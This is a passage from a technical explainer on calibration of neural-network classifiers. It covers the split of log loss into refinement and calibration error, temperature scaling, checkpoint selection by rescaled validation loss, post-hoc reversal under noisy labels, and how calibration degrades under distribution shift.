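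Earlier work had already split log loss into refinement error and calibration error. Berta and colleagues prove that refinement error is the lowest log loss that any correction of the network's probabilities can reach, so calibration error is the loss that the best correction would remove. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes calibration error but not refinement error.

The two invented checkpoints from the measurement discussion show why this matters. The table splits their log loss by whether the first answer is right.

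| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.531 | 0.698 |
| Calibration error | 0.001 | 0.200 |
| Refinement error | 0.530 | 0.498 |

Anyone who can correct the probabilities should choose B, because its refinement error is lower.

### Estimating both errors after each epoch

Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling instead of searching over every possible correction, because a flexible enough correction would overfit a finite validation set. After each epoch, they fit a temperature to the validation data. They estimate refinement error as the log loss after rescaling, and calibration error as the amount by which rescaling reduces the loss.

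If one temperature isn't the best possible correction, the refinement estimate includes some calibration error. Overfitting is a smaller worry, since the method fits only one number. Fitting the temperature on one part of the validation data and measuring the loss on another worked no better.

In one experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration error reached its minimum first, then the total validation loss, and last refinement error, which measures how poorly the network tells the classes apart. The network was trained without weight decay to make this effect easy to see. At the epoch with the lowest validation loss, calibration was already getting worse while refinement was still improving.

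In this run, from the epoch where the loss was lowest to the epoch where refinement error was lowest, the loss rose only because calibration error rose. The overconfidence in that period was therefore a problem of scale. Further training would do damage that rescaling can't repair only after refinement error also began to rise.

### Results on images and tables

For their main image experiments, Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet on three datasets, ten times each. Each run lasted 300 epochs and used weight decay. They used several rules to choose a checkpoint from each run, then applied temperature scaling to every chosen checkpoint. The table shows the average test log loss after temperature scaling for three of these rules.

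| Network and data | Chosen by validation error | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by rescaled validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.001 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| Wide ResNet, house numbers | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

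Choosing the stopping point by rescaled loss instead of validation loss lowered test loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, but made no clear difference on the house numbers. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point, from 94.6% to 95.1% for the ResNet-18. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100, so the lower loss there came from more informative probabilities.

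These gains are modest, and all the checkpoints had an ECE of about 2% or less after rescaling.

Berta and colleagues also tested two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, on 196 tabular datasets. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by rescaled loss lowered the final log loss in most cases. On average, training stopped earliest when they chose by validation loss, and later when they chose by rescaled loss or accuracy. This pattern also appeared with XGBoost, so it isn't specific to neural networks. However, they used each rule to choose the training settings as well as the stopping point, so some of the improvement in log loss may come from better settings.

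They noticed that the learning-rate schedule and regularisation strength affected how calibration error changed during training, but did not study this systematically.

### Why the two minima differ

Berta and colleagues explain the separate minima with logistic regression on two bell-shaped clouds of examples, one for each class. The model's scores then form two bell curves as well. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of each curve and $a$ the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The error rate is

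$$\Phi\left(-\frac{a}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Refinement error also depends only on $a$, and the model is perfectly calibrated when $s=a$.

For example, an error rate of 20% corresponds to $a \approx 1.68$. If training has made the weights so large that $s$ is 3.37, the model is overconfident, and the right temperature is $s/a = 2$. In this setting, a single temperature removes all the calibration error and leaves refinement error unchanged.

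Nothing in training forces $s$ and $a$ to be equal. Berta and colleagues calculated both for different strengths of an L2 penalty, which is roughly like varying the length of training. In one example, the best possible classifier had an error rate of 10% and there were half as many input features as training examples. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the rescaled loss by 2% in that example, and by as much as 25% in other settings.

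Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. When most inputs are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum at a stronger penalty, which corresponds to stopping earlier. The image networks show the same order. When only a few inputs are informative, refinement error reaches its minimum first. The model can then start to get worse at separating the classes while it is still underconfident, so overconfidence isn't always the first sign of training too long.

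### When the better checkpoint changes places

The choice of checkpoint matters more when many training labels are wrong. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, studied CIFAR-10 pictures with new labels from people, who disagreed with the original labels on between 9% and 40% of the pictures. The validation and test labels were equally noisy. They trained eight ResNet-18s for 100 epochs on each set of labels and corrected the results in three ways:

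- Temperature scaling.
- Weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over all epochs up to the chosen one.
- Ensembling, which averages the rescaled logits of the eight networks.

Post-hoc reversal occurs when such a correction changes which of two checkpoints is better. The table compares the epoch at which the uncorrected networks had the lowest validation loss to the epoch that was best after all three corrections. Each pair of losses gives the test loss at the earlier epoch, then at the later one. The last row is for a different network, which classifies land use in satellite pictures.

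| Data | Epoch chosen before → after correction | Uncorrected loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 90 → 100 | 0.435 → 0.433 | 0.234 → 0.233 |
| 9% wrong | 10 → 53 | 0.722 → 0.977 | 0.608 → 0.543 |
| 17% wrong | 8 → 31 | 1.009 → 1.189 | 0.916 → 0.859 |
| 40% wrong | 8 → 25 | 1.511 → 1.643 | 1.437 → 1.399 |
| Satellite pictures | 2 → 50 | 1.583 → 2.831 | 1.494 → 1.305 |

With the original labels, both rules chose nearly the same epoch. With noisy labels, the uncorrected loss was clearly worse at the later epoch, but the corrected loss was better. The satellite labels were mostly right, but a picture alone often doesn't show what a building is for, and this ambiguity has a similar effect to wrong labels.

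Temperature scaling explains only part of this. On the labels that were 40% wrong, the best temperature rose during training, so the networks did become more overconfident, but their answers also got worse. When Ranjan and colleagues chose epochs by error instead of loss, the error of a single network rose from 46.8% at about epoch 10 to 49.7% at epoch 24. Temperature scaling can't reverse that rise because it doesn't change a single network's answers. After averaging and ensembling, however, error fell from 44.3% to 42.9%. That is close to the best possible, since even a classifier that always gave the original label would disagree with about 40% of these test labels.

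Ranjan and colleagues think averaging helps because the network's predictions are unstable on mislabelled pictures. From one epoch to the next, the predicted class changed about twice as often for mislabelled training pictures as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of what the network memorised about the wrong labels and keeps what it learned from the right ones. Even without an ensemble, using only weight averaging and temperature scaling, choosing the epoch after correction lowered error from 27.1% to 24.8% on the labels that were 17% wrong.

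Correction can also change how learning rate schedules rank. On the satellite pictures, a constant learning rate gave the worst results before correction and the best after it.

They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on a small set of conversations for six epochs. Between the first and second epochs, its log loss on new text rose without correction but fell with it. Averaging and rescaling raised its score on MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier, only from 46.6% to 47.0%.

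Ranjan and colleagues expect no such reversal when labels are clean, regularisation is strong or there is enough data to avoid much repetition. These conditions limit overfitting, so more training usually helps even without correction.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The table compares the three rules for the usual case in which calibration gets worse before refinement does.

| Choose the lowest | Usual stopping point | Confidence before rescaling | Suitable when |
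|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | Late | Often much too high | Only the answers matter |
| Validation loss | Earliest | Closest to accuracy, but often still too high | Nobody will correct the probabilities |
| Rescaled validation loss | Later than validation loss | Too high | Someone will correct the probabilities |

Validation error is a crude guide to the quality of probabilities because it only counts wrong answers. On the house numbers, the networks with the lowest validation error had the highest log loss even after rescaling, and choosing by validation error often gave poor log loss on tabular data too. Berta and colleagues suggest that anyone who doesn't want to fit a temperature after every epoch use the Brier score, which reacts less strongly to overconfidence than log loss does.

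Choosing a checkpoint after a full run is also different from deciding when to end the run. A common stopping rule ends training once validation loss has not improved for a set number of epochs. This could end the run before refinement error reaches its minimum, so the better checkpoint would never be produced. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compared validation measures for both decisions. It found that the measure the user cares about was usually best for choosing a checkpoint afterwards, while the same loss function as in training was generally better for deciding when to stop. Neither rule held everywhere.

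An ensemble may not need a separate temperature if training stops when the ensemble's own validation loss stops improving. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found no significant further benefit from rescaling ensembles trained this way.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) makes the separation part of training. Its method first trains the network's features to keep the classes apart, then freezes them and trains only the last layer, with extra loss terms for calibration.

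### What one temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling works best when all the confidences are distorted in the same way. At checkpoint B, one group of answers had 98% confidence but was right only 83% of the time, and the other had 60% confidence but was right only 38% of the time. If we treat "is the first answer right?" as a two-class question, the best temperature is about 2.5. This temperature lowers the 98% to 83%, which matches the first group's accuracy, but lowers the 60% only to 54%. It removes 0.190 of the 0.200 of calibration error but leaves the second group overconfident by 16 percentage points.

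Rescaling also doesn't help with choosing which answers to check if the choice depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. With two classes, the least confident tenth of the answers is the same before and after rescaling. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studied networks that classify each pixel of an image, found that rescaling either didn't affect or slightly worsened the choice of pixels to pass on for review. But rescaling can change which answers fall below a fixed threshold. If a medical system sends every picture below 90% confidence to a physician, correcting its overconfidence will make it send more pictures.

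Fitting one temperature takes few held-out examples, but choosing among many checkpoints by their loss after rescaling takes more. In Berta and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the advantage of choosing this way became clear only at about 1,600 validation examples.

### When the data change

The most serious limit of rescaling is that a temperature fits only the kind of data used to choose it. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time on clear pictures, and a temperature has lowered its confidence to 80%. If fog reduces its accuracy to 60% but the logits stay the same size, its confidence stays at 80%, which is 20 points too high. A higher temperature would correct this, but we can't tell from the clear pictures how high it should be.

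*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of methods on data that differs from the training data. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), it showed that calibration gets worse even where networks keep part of their accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that corrections fitted after training were insufficient in the 2019 tests, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

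For newer networks, too, Hekler and colleagues found that rescaling confidence after training worked well on mildly distorted pictures but much less well as the distortion grew. On severely distorted pictures, it could leave calibration worse than no correction at all. This makes sense for the newer networks that were underconfident on ordinary pictures, because rescaling raises their confidence, which does harm once accuracy has dropped.

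*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on satellite pictures with artificial clouds. Rescaling with a temperature fitted on clear pictures did not reduce ECE at a medium level of cloud (40.3%, compared with 40.0% without rescaling), but it improved log loss, even under heavier cloud. Replacing the last layer with one based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

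*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that the more elaborate corrections for graph networks fail in the same way, because their developers also fitted and tested them on unchanged data. Another option is to give more weight to validation examples that resemble the new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this works only if the probability of each label for a given input stays the same and the old data cover the kinds of input found in the new data.

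### Probabilities straight from the model

Overconfidence harms people who use a network's probabilities without rescaling them, even if it is only a problem of scale. The satellite networks that gave the best corrected results at epoch 50 had an uncorrected loss of 2.83, compared with 1.58 at epoch 2. Someone who used the later checkpoint without rescaling it would get far worse probabilities than someone who stopped early.

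The developer can prevent this by dividing the weights and constants of the network's last layer by the temperature before releasing it, so that the network gives the corrected probabilities directly. A user with some labelled data can make the correction without access to the network by dividing the logarithms of its probabilities by a temperature and applying softmax again.

If neither is possible, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is the safest of the three. Training with stronger weight decay or a loss that limits confidence can reduce the remaining overconfidence, though such a loss may make the probabilities harder to correct later.
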